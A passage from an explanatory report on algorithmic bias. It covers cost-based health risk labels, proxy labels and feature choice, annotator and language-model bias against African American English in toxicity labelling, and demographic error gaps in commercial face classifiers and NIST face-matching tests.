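Each model was best at predicting the label it was trained on. A developer who tested all three against total cost would choose the first by a clear margin, while one who tested them against chronic conditions would choose the last by about the same margin. The right choice depends on what the programme is for, which cannot be determined from the holdout set.

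Even a hospital that cares mainly about money has little reason to prefer total cost. Care management saves money by preventing emergencies, but it tends to increase spending on primary care and help at home, so the relevant costs are the avoidable ones. The model trained on chronic conditions was only half a point behind the total-cost model on avoidable costs, and the Black share of its highest-risk group was nearly twice as large. The model trained on avoidable cost did better than the total-cost model on both avoidable costs and chronic conditions.

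*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* supports changing the label, using a measure based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, Black and white patients differed by 0.47 on this measure when the label was total cost (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). When the label was chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically significant. A developer could use such a measure to compare candidate labels, but two groups can score similarly even if the label is wrong for both.

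### What changed afterwards

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in those data had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The bias persisted in this larger dataset because its labels were also costs.

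The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same patients, features and training procedure, but replaced the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The researchers hoped that a later version of the product would include such improvements.

The study did not name the product, but New York's insurance and health regulators soon identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. Government Technology reports that on 25 October 2019 the regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to show that the program was not discriminatory or stop using it. In Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, the company said that the program also used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in patients' care. This information could help a doctor who is already considering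 a patient, but it does not change the order in which a cost score ranks people.

There is little sign that the industry has stopped using cost as a label. Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told the US Senate that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today", and that developers often described cost predictors as predicting "health needs". He added that the same problem affects poorer, rural and less-educated patients, and anyone else who gets less care than they need. He gave no figures and did not say whether Optum's product was among those still in use. He also has a professional interest, having co-founded a company that evaluates medical algorithms.

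In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) draw on work with dozens of health-care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. In their experience, a badly chosen label causes bias far more often than unrepresentative data does. They advise organisations to write down what an algorithm should ideally predict before looking at what it does predict. Finding out what it does predict can take effort. In their example, the team using a "risk engine" cannot say which variable it predicts, and the answer is in the developer's promotional material.

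### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

A developer who has no better label can still choose the features more carefully. As the first section described, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that adding a feature can improve predictions of a proxy while worsening predictions of the target. The version of their paper published in 2024 gives an exact formula for the effect.

Let Y be the target and Y′ the proxy. A small model predicts the average of Y′ from features X, and a large model predicts it from X and an additional feature Z. Write G for the amount by which adding Z reduces the mean squared error on the proxy. Write C for the average covariance between the large model's predictions and the target among people with the same X. Covariance is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Then

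large model's error on Y − small model's error on Y = G − 2C

G cannot be negative, so with enough data an extra feature never harms predictions of the proxy. But if C is zero or negative, any feature that changes the predictions makes them worse for the target.

C has to be more than half of G, so a positive C is not always enough. G is also the average variance of the large model's predictions among people with the same X, so using Z helps only if the target moves, on average, more than half as far as the prediction does. Suppose the small model's prediction is right on average for people with the same X, and Z raises the prediction for some of them by 10. The error falls from 6 to 4 if their true average is 6 higher, but grows from 4 to 6 if it is only 4 higher.

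By this rule, purely random label errors are harmless. If Y′ is Y plus an error unrelated to any of the features, the target changes by exactly as much as the prediction, so C equals G and adding Z reduces the error on the target by G, just as it does on the proxy. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that the usual advice to include every available feature holds in this case.

Their main illustration is the heavily policed neighbourhood from the first section, where people build up an arrest record with fewer offences. In their simulation, every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Offending and policing each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, and past offending has a correlation of 0.4 with future offending. If the neighbourhood has no effect on offending, their equations give these mean squared errors for models trained on arrests:

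| Features | Error on future arrests | Error on future offending |
|---|---|---|
| None (same prediction for everyone) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Adding the neighbourhood makes the model much better at predicting arrests, but makes its predictions of offending worse than having no model. If people in heavily policed neighbourhoods really do offend more, adding the neighbourhood can improve predictions of offending. With the other numbers unchanged, it does so once the neighbourhood's correlation with offending exceeds about 0.38.

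A developer with only arrest data cannot measure that correlation, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 felony cases from an American county and simulated future offending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood was better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again than people of the same age and arrest record arrested elsewhere, and including it was better when they were sufficiently more likely to do so.

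### Leaving features out of the health data

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could run a test on the health-care data without simulating the target separately. Obermeyer and colleagues had released an artificial version of their dataset that imitates its statistical patterns while protecting patients' privacy. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used this version to train two models to predict future cost. The larger model used 150 features, covering current health, past costs, age, sex and race. The smaller one used only the 128 features that describe current health.

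They then ranked patients by predicted cost and counted how many of the top-ranked patients had at least three chronic conditions in the following year. The smaller model selected more of these high-need patients, however many places the programme had. It also selected more Black patients.

This can happen because past costs help predict future costs even when they don't reflect how ill a patient is. Of two equally ill patients, the one who had more treatment last year will probably have more again. Without past costs, the model has to rely on illness, much as the admissions rubric made models rely on the criteria that officers cared about.

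The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from removing past costs. The larger model also used race, which the commercial program did not, so a developer who removed only past costs from that program might gain less. Dropping features also fixes only part of the problem, because the smaller model still learns to predict cost, and so conditions that are expensive to treat will count for more than equally serious ones that are cheap to treat.

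### What a better label costs

At this hospital, a better label was already in the medical records, but using it took medical knowledge and several rounds of experiment to decide which conditions to count and how to extract them. Developers who rely on other people's datasets may not realise that a label is a proxy. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that dataset documentation point out labels at high risk of bias, and mentions cost, used in place of need, as an example of a proxy.

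Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the target for a smaller group if measuring it for everyone would be too expensive. Even a group too small to train a model can serve as a test set for comparing models with different features. The cross-validation in the admissions experiment failed because it lacked such a test set. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) propose using diagrams of cause and effect to judge when a proxy label is biased, but drawing one requires knowing how the label arose.

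The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label. A condition usually enters the record after a doctor diagnoses it, so someone who rarely sees a doctor may look healthier than they are. Laboratory results have a similar weakness because doctors test only some patients. The Black patients at this hospital had fewer outpatient visits despite being sicker, so they probably had more undiagnosed illness. If so, the 26.3% difference is an underestimate, and a model trained on recorded conditions would still rank Black patients too low, though by less than a model trained on costs.

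Testing people whether or not they have sought care would avoid much of this problem. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which a US government agency runs every two years, combines interviews with laboratory tests, so it can find diabetes that no doctor has diagnosed. The survey takes a lot of work for the number of people it reaches. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) used four rounds of it, from 2011 to 2018, and had about 18,000 suitable people.

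Leaving features out can do harm when the label records the illness itself. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues predicted diabetes from age and body mass index, with and without race and ethnicity, and assumed that screening is worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 1.5%. Without race, the model gave a slim 30-year-old Asian patient a risk of 1.15%, although about 2% of Asian patients with that score had diabetes. Under this model, nearly 14% of all Asian patients would have gone without a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have had a test they did not need. Two of the researchers, Goel and Nyarko, also wrote the paper that recommends leaving features out. The two results are consistent because a feature that helps to predict diabetes is useful when the label records diabetes but may be harmful when the label records spending.

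Labels based on direct measurements of the body can also be biased. Obermeyer and colleagues' playbook gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin and are less accurate for Black patients.

Even a perfect measure of illness would only be a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from a care programme. The hospital wants to enrol the people whom extra care would help most, and it assumes that these are the people with the greatest needs. But extra care may do little for someone whose conditions are numerous but stable, or too advanced for more appointments to help. To test the assumption, a health system would have to offer places to a random selection of the patients it is considering and compare their later health with that of the others.

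## Toxic-language datasets: labels that depend on who is judging

Whether a message is toxic depends partly on who wrote it, whom it was for and who is reading it, so a toxicity label is not simply right or wrong in the way a recorded diagnosis of diabetes is. Software that finds toxic messages still needs labels to learn from, so researchers and companies pay people to judge short texts one at a time. If most of these people misunderstand the way one group speaks, the labels will reflect that misunderstanding.

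### How researchers make the datasets

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets. Davidson and colleagues made the first in 2017 by searching Twitter for 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech. At least three paid online workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive, or neither. Of the 24,783 tweets, 77% were labelled "offensive", probably because of the search terms. Founta and colleagues published the second collection, of about 100,000 tweets, in 2018. Five workers labelled each tweet "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "none".

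When workers disagree, the majority's answer usually becomes the label. This works well against careless mistakes. If three workers each make an independent mistake on 10% of tweets, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. But if a tweet is harmless and only 20% of workers know the author's dialect well enough to see that, a majority vote of five workers will label it offensive 94% of the time, and the label will not record any disagreement.

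### Tweets in African American English

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, spoken by many Black Americans and some other people. In AAE, "his ass" can simply mean "him". Perspective, a widely used toxicity-scoring tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%.

Sap and colleagues identified AAE with a program that estimates how likely a tweet is to be in AAE or in "white-aligned" English. It had learned from 60 million tweets and census data which words are typical of areas with different racial make-ups. The estimated probability of AAE correlated with the label "offensive" in the Davidson data (0.42) and with "abusive" in the Founta data (0.35). Neither result depended on any single word. But a weaker correlation with "hateful" in the Founta data fell from 0.14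 to 0.05 without the tweets that contained two variants of the n-word.

The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection, using a random 73% of the tweets for training, 12% for validation and 15% for testing. For the false positive rates in the table, every label other than the one named counts as negative.

| Training data | Measure on the test set | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
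| Davidson | Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Davidson | False positive rate, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta | Accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Founta | False positive rate, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The Davidson classifier was more accurate on tweets in African American English (AAE) because most of them had the same label, as with women in the Adult data. The published error rates imply that roughly nine in ten of the AAE test tweets were labeled "offensive".

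Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on two collections of tweets that nobody had labelled for toxicity. One had 56 million tweets, which they sorted by estimated dialect. The other had 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey. The table shows the average probability the classifiers gave each label.

| Tweets sorted by | Label | AAE or Black authors | White-aligned English or white authors |
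|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | "offensive" | 38.7% | 18.5% |
| Dialect | "abusive" | 24.6% | 11.4% |
| Author's stated race | "offensive" | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| Author's stated race | "abusive" | 10.8% | 7.4% |

The gap is smaller when the tweets are sorted by the author's race, probably because Black authors write many of their tweets in standard English. This comparison is still a useful check because it does not rely on the dialect program. Both comparisons assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other, an assumption the researchers acknowledge they did not test.

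In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found the same kind of disparity in all of them. Davidson and Weber had helped create the first of the collections that Sap and colleagues examined.

### What separate error rates reveal

The overall accuracy of the two classifiers, 91.4% and 81.4%, did not reveal the problem because the same kind of worker had labelled the training and test tweets. When a classifier flagged a harmless AAE tweet that the workers had also misread, the flag counted as correct. The program at St George's passed its test in the same way.

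Separate false positive rates reveal a problem when a classifier flags tweets that its annotators did not label "offensive". It may do this because it relies on individual words. If a word nearly always appears in tweets labelled "offensive", the classifier will tend to flag even the few tweets where the annotators saw that the word was harmless.

These rates still don't capture all of the bias. Suppose that speakers of a dialect would find 200 of 1,000 tweets offensive, and that annotators label those 200 offensive along with 200 that the speakers would find harmless. A classifier flags all 400 and another 120 of the remaining 600. Its false positive rate is 20% (120 of 600) measured against the labels, but 40% (320 of 800) measured against the speakers' judgments. Even a classifier that reproduced the annotators' labels perfectly, with a false positive rate of zero against those labels,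 would have a rate of 25% against the speakers' judgments.

To find the rest of the bias, researchers need labels from people who know the dialect, or pairs of sentences that differ only in dialect.

### Telling annotators about the author

Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators would judge AAE tweets differently if they were told the dialect or the author's probable race. They took 1,351 tweets from the two collections and had five workers judge each one under each of three conditions, with different workers in each condition. The control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its estimated dialect, and a third was told that the author was probably Black, or probably of another group. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

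| Information given | Could offend anyone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the control group were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on whether workers were offended themselves.

The instructions for the second and third groups also explained that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave examples from AAE. The experiment therefore tested a short lesson about the dialect as well as information about the author. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers did not train a new classifier on the revised labels, so it is unclear how much the lesson would have reduced bias in a model.

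The wording of the question affected the answers more than the lesson did. In the control group, the share of "yes" answers was 15.6 percentage points higher when workers were asked whether a tweet could offend anyone than when they were asked whether it offended them. Two datasets could therefore label the same tweets differently because their makers phrased the question differently.

### Disagreement that follows annotators' beliefs

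Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found in *Annotators with Attitudes* that disagreement often follows people's beliefs. This makes it a bigger problem than random disagreement, which would do little harm, like the random label errors in the image benchmarks. The researchers asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. The more strongly people agreed with statements that denied racial inequality or expressed resentment of minorities, the less racist they found anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57).

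The pattern was much weaker for AAE posts. People who scored higher for racist beliefs rated these posts as slightly more racist, with a correlation of 0.09. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which contained swearing or slurs. Conservatives rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English. Hiring more Black annotators may therefore not be enough to correct the labels, because an annotator's race is a poor guide to whether they know the dialect or how they feel about it.

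Whether conservative annotators are more or less likely to label a post as toxic also depends on the material. *Annotators with Attitudes* found that conservatives were less likely to see anti-Black posts as racist. But in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, annotators further to the right were somewhat more likely to label posts as hate speech. No single correction for an annotator's politics would work for both datasets.

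### One correct label or several

One proposed remedy is to give annotators better instructions and training, so that they agree on the correct label. The best argument for this is that some disagreements come from mistakes. An annotator who thinks "his ass" is an insult has misunderstood the sentence, and there is no reason to keep that label as a point of view. Platforms also have to decide whether to remove a post, and they should treat similar posts alike. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that experts and crowd workers have similar biases, and cites earlier work that recommends better training.

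Detailed instructions have not prevented the problem. As Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues point out, the makers of both the Davidson and Founta collections gave their workers detailed definitions, but these do not help someone who misunderstands a sentence. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that telling annotators about a text's author sometimes reinforces their prejudices.

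The other remedy is to keep every annotator's judgment and train models to predict the range of answers, or the answers of particular groups. *Annotators with Attitudes* supports this approach. The main advantage of this approach is that it keeps information that a majority vote discards. With the individual answers, an analyst could compare annotators who know AAE with those who don't, or check whether a label depends on annotators' politics.

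Annotators often disagree when they rate texts for moderation. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) examined four moderation datasets in which people had rated texts on four- or five-point scales. Annotators were unanimous on 36% of the texts in one dataset, 11% in another and less than 2% in the other two. Unanimity is harder to reach on such scales than on a yes-or-no question, but the average annotator still differed from the majority on between 26% and 47% of texts.

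The strongest objection to keeping every annotator's answer is that someone still has to decide whose answers count. The data would include the judgments of people who see nothing wrong with racist posts, and even if a model predicts the full range of opinion, the platform must still choose which posts to remove. The method also can't recover opinions that nobody collected. People who don't speak African American English (AAE) are over-represented on Mechanical Turk, so many tweets in AAE may have no annotator who understands them.

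The first remedy seems better for misunderstandings of dialect, and the second for real differences in values, such as how much swearing is acceptable. But researchers can tell which kind of disagreement they have only if they keep the individual answers and know something about the people who gave them, so the answers are worth keeping even when the final product needs a single label.

Better labels may not be enough under either approach. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) argues that a model can exaggerate the link between AAE and abuse even when every label is correct. It proposes adversarial training, which penalises a classifier for retaining information about dialect. The aim is similar to that of removing gender from the admissions embeddings.

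### Language models as annotators and moderators

Researchers increasingly use large language models to label texts, and *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that platforms are turning to them for moderation as Perspective is phased out. A language model needs no labelled tweets for this, since a user can describe the task in a written instruction called a prompt. But it has learned from large amounts of human writing and may have absorbed the same attitudes to dialect.

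In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations. He wrote 20 short messages in both standard English and African American English (AAE), keeping the meaning the same, and asked the models whether each was toxic. Eighteen of the 19 models rated the AAE versions as toxic more often, and the average gap was 9.1 percentage points. All 19 were more likely to label the AAE versions as angry, by an average of 15.3 points.

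Both versions of each pair have the same meaning, so the test needs no human labels and does not depend on the assumption that people who use different dialects write equally toxic messages. However, 20 constructed pairs may not represent how people write, and the size of the gap can't be compared directly with the 2019 results, which came from real tweets.

The models were 3.1 points more likely to call a person with a Black name hireable than one with a white name, but 30.5 points less likely to call a person hireable if they wrote in African American English. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that is easiest to check for. An audit that only swapped names, as many hiring studies do, would have missed the penalty for dialect.

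### Whose labels the models are scored against

Researchers who use a language model as an annotator usually check its answers against a small set of human labels. Törnberg argues that this check is unlikely to reveal the bias, and if the human annotators misread African American English in the same way, a model could score better by sharing their mistakes. These labels often come from a few people with similar backgrounds. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of anti-immigrant comments on TikTok, six people living in Germany provided the reference labels, and five identified as white.

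Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, which compared three language models with individual annotators on four datasets about toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The models were at most about five points more likely to agree with one demographic group than another, and the group they agreed with more varied. For example, the models agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness, but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets.

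This does not contradict Törnberg's result, because Brown and colleagues compared groups of annotators, not dialects. If Black and white annotators rate AAE similarly, as they did in *Annotators with Attitudes*, a model can agree equally with both groups and still penalise AAE.

Labels from speakers of the dialect give a more direct test. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected judgments of emotion in 875 tweets. For tweets with many AAE features, they used only the judgments of three African American annotators who speak AAE. Among tweets in which the annotators saw no anger, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, detected it in 60% of those with many AAE features and 25% of the others. GPT-based models also had a false positive rate more than twice as high on AAE as on other tweets. AAE swear words had a stronger effect on the judgments of the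 models and of annotators who did not speak AAE than on those of the AAE speakers. The result suggests that the models misread AAE as outsiders do, although three people cannot represent all AAE speakers and anger is not the same as toxicity.

Chance and Chang tested eight systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as a friendly or proud term. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post. They measured each system's agreement with the majority of these annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs, and for the n-word it was negative for nearly every system. One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

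The comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems. The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, whereas some of the moderation models only classified texts as harmful or not. WildGuard's makers also designed it for conversations with chatbots, not social media posts. But platforms may use such models without giving them any information about the author, and the models would then make the same errors.

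Reclaimed slurs can also distort comparisons between groups. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, but no more than 3.6% for any other group. Eight of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups. When the researchers compared the same sentences with only the group's name changed, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points. An audit therefore needs similar test items for each group to measure how a model treats the groups themselves, though wrongly flagging reclaimed slurs still silences the people who use them.

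Chance and Chang's study also tests whether better instructions help, because they repeated it with definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use in the prompt. The definitions improved the results of four systems and worsened those of two. The other two systems could not take new instructions. Even with the definitions, only two systems were right more often than a rule that called every slur reclaimed, which would have been correct for 59% of the posts.

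One of the improved systems, Google's ShieldGemma, became less likely to flag reclaimed slurs after the researchers added a sentence saying that such slurs were allowed, but it also became less likely to flag derogatory ones. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) warn in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that making a filter less sensitive to protect speakers of a dialect from false accusations can also leave them less protected from abuse.

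## Face images: groups missing from both training and test data

Suppose a group makes up 5% of a test set, and a model is wrong about 35% of that group and 1% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is

0.05 × 35% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.7%

so it scores 97.3%. Every label can be correct, and the score is accurate for any population with the same mix of people. But, as when group B was scarce in the first section's example, it hides the errors on the small group, which are more likely if the group is also rare in the training data.

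In 2014, Facebook's DeepFace system scored 97.35% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, then the standard benchmark for face recognition. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) points out that the celebrities in that benchmark were an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white, and that nobody had broken the score down by race or sex.

### A balanced set of faces

Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender classification, in which a program labels a face male or female. They first examined two existing benchmarks, IJB-A and Adience. IJB-A was a US government dataset whose makers had aimed for geographical diversity, and Adience was made for classifying age and gender. The researchers sorted the people in each dataset by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, counting types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

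Both benchmarks had few darker-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a third, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. It contains the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because many of their legislators were women and because skin types in Africa and northern Europe are at opposite ends of the range. A surgical dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. The gender labels came from names, titles and appearance.

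| | IJB-A | Adience | Pilot Parliaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with labels | 500 | 2,194 | 1,270 |
| Darker-skinned women | 4.4% | 7.4% | 21.3% |
| Darker-skinned men | 16.0% | 6.4% | 25.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2% | 44.6% | 23.3% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4% | 41.6% | 30.3% |

IJB-A had only about 22 darker-skinned women. Adience was more than half female, so checking its balance by sex alone would not have revealed a problem.

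### Three commercial systems

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table shows the percentage of faces each classifier got wrong.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
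| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. There were about 270 darker-skinned women, so the standard error of IBM's 34.7% error rate is 2.9 points, and the true rate is probably between 29% and 40%. IBM's 0.3% for lighter-skinned men comes from one error among about 385 people.

The mix of people in a test set has a large effect on the overall error rate. If the test set had used IJB-A's mix of people and each group's error rate had stayed the same, Microsoft's overall error would have been 2.2% instead of 6.3%, and IBM's 5.1% instead of 12.1%.

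Breaking the results down only by sex or only by skin type would also have hidden part of the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women, about half its rate for darker-skinned women, and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, about two-thirds of that rate.

### What the audit could establish about causes

Almost all the darker-skinned people in the benchmark were African legislators, and most of the lighter-skinned ones were European. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and more consistent poses, and these differences, rather than the faces themselves, could have caused the gap in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose parliament had good, consistent photographs of 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned people. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The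 other two classifiers had error rates of 33% and 36% for darker-skinned women, and no more than 6% for any other group. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so the error rates for that group are imprecise, but image quality is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

The audit could not show that the companies' training data caused the gap. None of the companies described its training data or reported scores on existing gender benchmarks, so nobody outside the companies knew how many darker-skinned women were in their training or test sets. It is plausible that these sets under-represented darker-skinned women, because the public datasets of the time did.

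The study does not isolate the effect of skin colour either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that people with darker skin may more often have face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training data. In an experiment published the same year, Vidya Muthukumar and colleagues digitally changed the skin tone in photographs and found that skin tone did not drive the errors. Their evidence pointed to differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks, and to classifiers treating make-up as a sign of a woman.

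Some of the gap may also come from where a company set its cut-off between male and female. Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, so it labelled darker faces male too often. A different cut-off would have misclassified fewer of the women but more of the men. None of the three products let customers adjust the cut-off.

### The follow-up audit

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, two months before publication. All three released new versions within seven months. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini tested these versions on the same portraits for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table shows the difference in error rate between the groups each product classified worst and best.

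| | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 points |

Darker-skinned women were still the worst-classified group for every product, but the gap had narrowed because the products made fewer errors on their faces, without getting worse at classifying anyone else. Amazon's product misclassified about 9% of the people overall and about 31% of the darker-skinned women.

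The comparison suggests that naming the companies led them to act, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the first audit when they announced their updates. The comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017. The improvement might also be smaller on other photographs, since the companies could have tuned their products to parliamentary portraits. They did not have the benchmark, but the published paper contained enough information to rebuild it.

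On a similar set of faces, IBM's own test found an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17% in the follow-up audit. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, whereas the auditors counted every answer. Suppose that a program's confidence falls below the cut-off for 20 of 100 women, and that it gets 14 of them wrong, along with 3 of the other 80. Its error rate is 17% for all the women but under 4% for those above the cut-off. Both figures are correct, but the second leaves out the 20 women for whom the program has no usable answer. In the first audit, IBM's program had the lowest confidence for darker-skinned women, so a fair report would also give the share of each group that the cut-off excludes. The auditors' figures also have omissions, though fewer, because they leave out any photograph in which a program found no face.

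Amazon objected that the auditors had used an outdated version of its product and that guessing a person's gender is different from recognising who the person is. The second point is correct, so the audit could not measure how often Amazon's software would misidentify someone. But that point does not address the finding about gender classification, which Amazon also sold.

### Whether balanced training data close the gap

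In public statements, Microsoft, IBM and Kairos all stressed the importance of training data, which suggests they had added more varied faces to theirs. But they may also have changed their algorithms, and they did not publish enough detail for anyone to separate the two effects.

Researchers who train their own models can vary the proportions of groups in the training data and keep everything else the same. In 2020, Vítor Albiero, Kai Zhang and Kevin Bowyer did this for face recognition, which is usually less accurate for women. They trained 42 models, using two datasets, three loss functions and seven ratios of men to women, and tested them on three other datasets. Training on equal numbers of men and women did not eliminate the accuracy gap. The gap was smallest when the training data contained more men than women, but the ratio with the smallest gap did not give the highest accuracy for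 either sex.

Matthew Gwilliam and colleagues found something similar for race in 2021. Models trained only on African faces, or on mixes with extra African faces, performed more equally across racial groups than models trained on a balanced mix.

Equal numbers give each group equal weight in training, but one group's faces may still be harder to tell apart, or its photographs may be worse. These experiments show that the training mix matters, since changing it changed the gaps between groups. They also show that a developer cannot find the best mix by counting faces, and has to compare each group's error rates on validation data. This fits the earlier findings that leaving a group out of training often did less harm than mislabelling it, and that more census data need not reduce disparities.

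Collecting more faces can also harm the people in the pictures. After the first audit, IBM built a more varied dataset from photographs on Flickr, whose users had not agreed to let their photographs be used for face recognition.

### Matching faces

A face recognition program compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the program treats them as showing the same person. In one-to-one matching, as when someone unlocks a phone, it compares a new photograph with one on file. In a one-to-many search, it looks for a face in a database, called a gallery. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive is a match between photographs of two different people.

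In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first large study of demographic differences in one-to-one and one-to-many face matching. It tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. In one-to-one matching, false positive rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

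Matching has become much more accurate since then. Patrick Grother of NIST shows in a June 2026 talk that current algorithms can use photographs of him taken in shadow or from the side to find his 2004 portrait among 12 million other people. But *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) still lists demographic differences among the remaining problems. In one search test, 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women who were not in the gallery produced a false match, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

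NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, reports that differences in false positives are much larger than differences in false negatives. False positives are generally more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the very young and the old. One algorithm's threshold was meant to give a false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. In comparisons between people of the same sex, age group and country of birth, the actual rates were:

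| | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

In NIST's search test, the gap between groups varied greatly by algorithm. One algorithm had a false positive rate about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, while another kept every group within three times the Eastern European women's rate. Part of the 200-fold difference is due to the gallery, which held 94,000 East Asian women and only 28,000 Eastern European women, so searches for East Asian women had more chances to produce a wrong match. Adjusting for this reduces the difference to roughly 60-fold.

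### Large ratios and small rates

The Security Industry Association, a trade group, argues that such ratios sound worse than they are. Its paper *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* gives an example in which an algorithm's false match rate was ten times higher for Black women than for white men, but still only 0.1%. The association adds that NIST tests every algorithm developers submit, and that companies are less likely to sell the weak ones.

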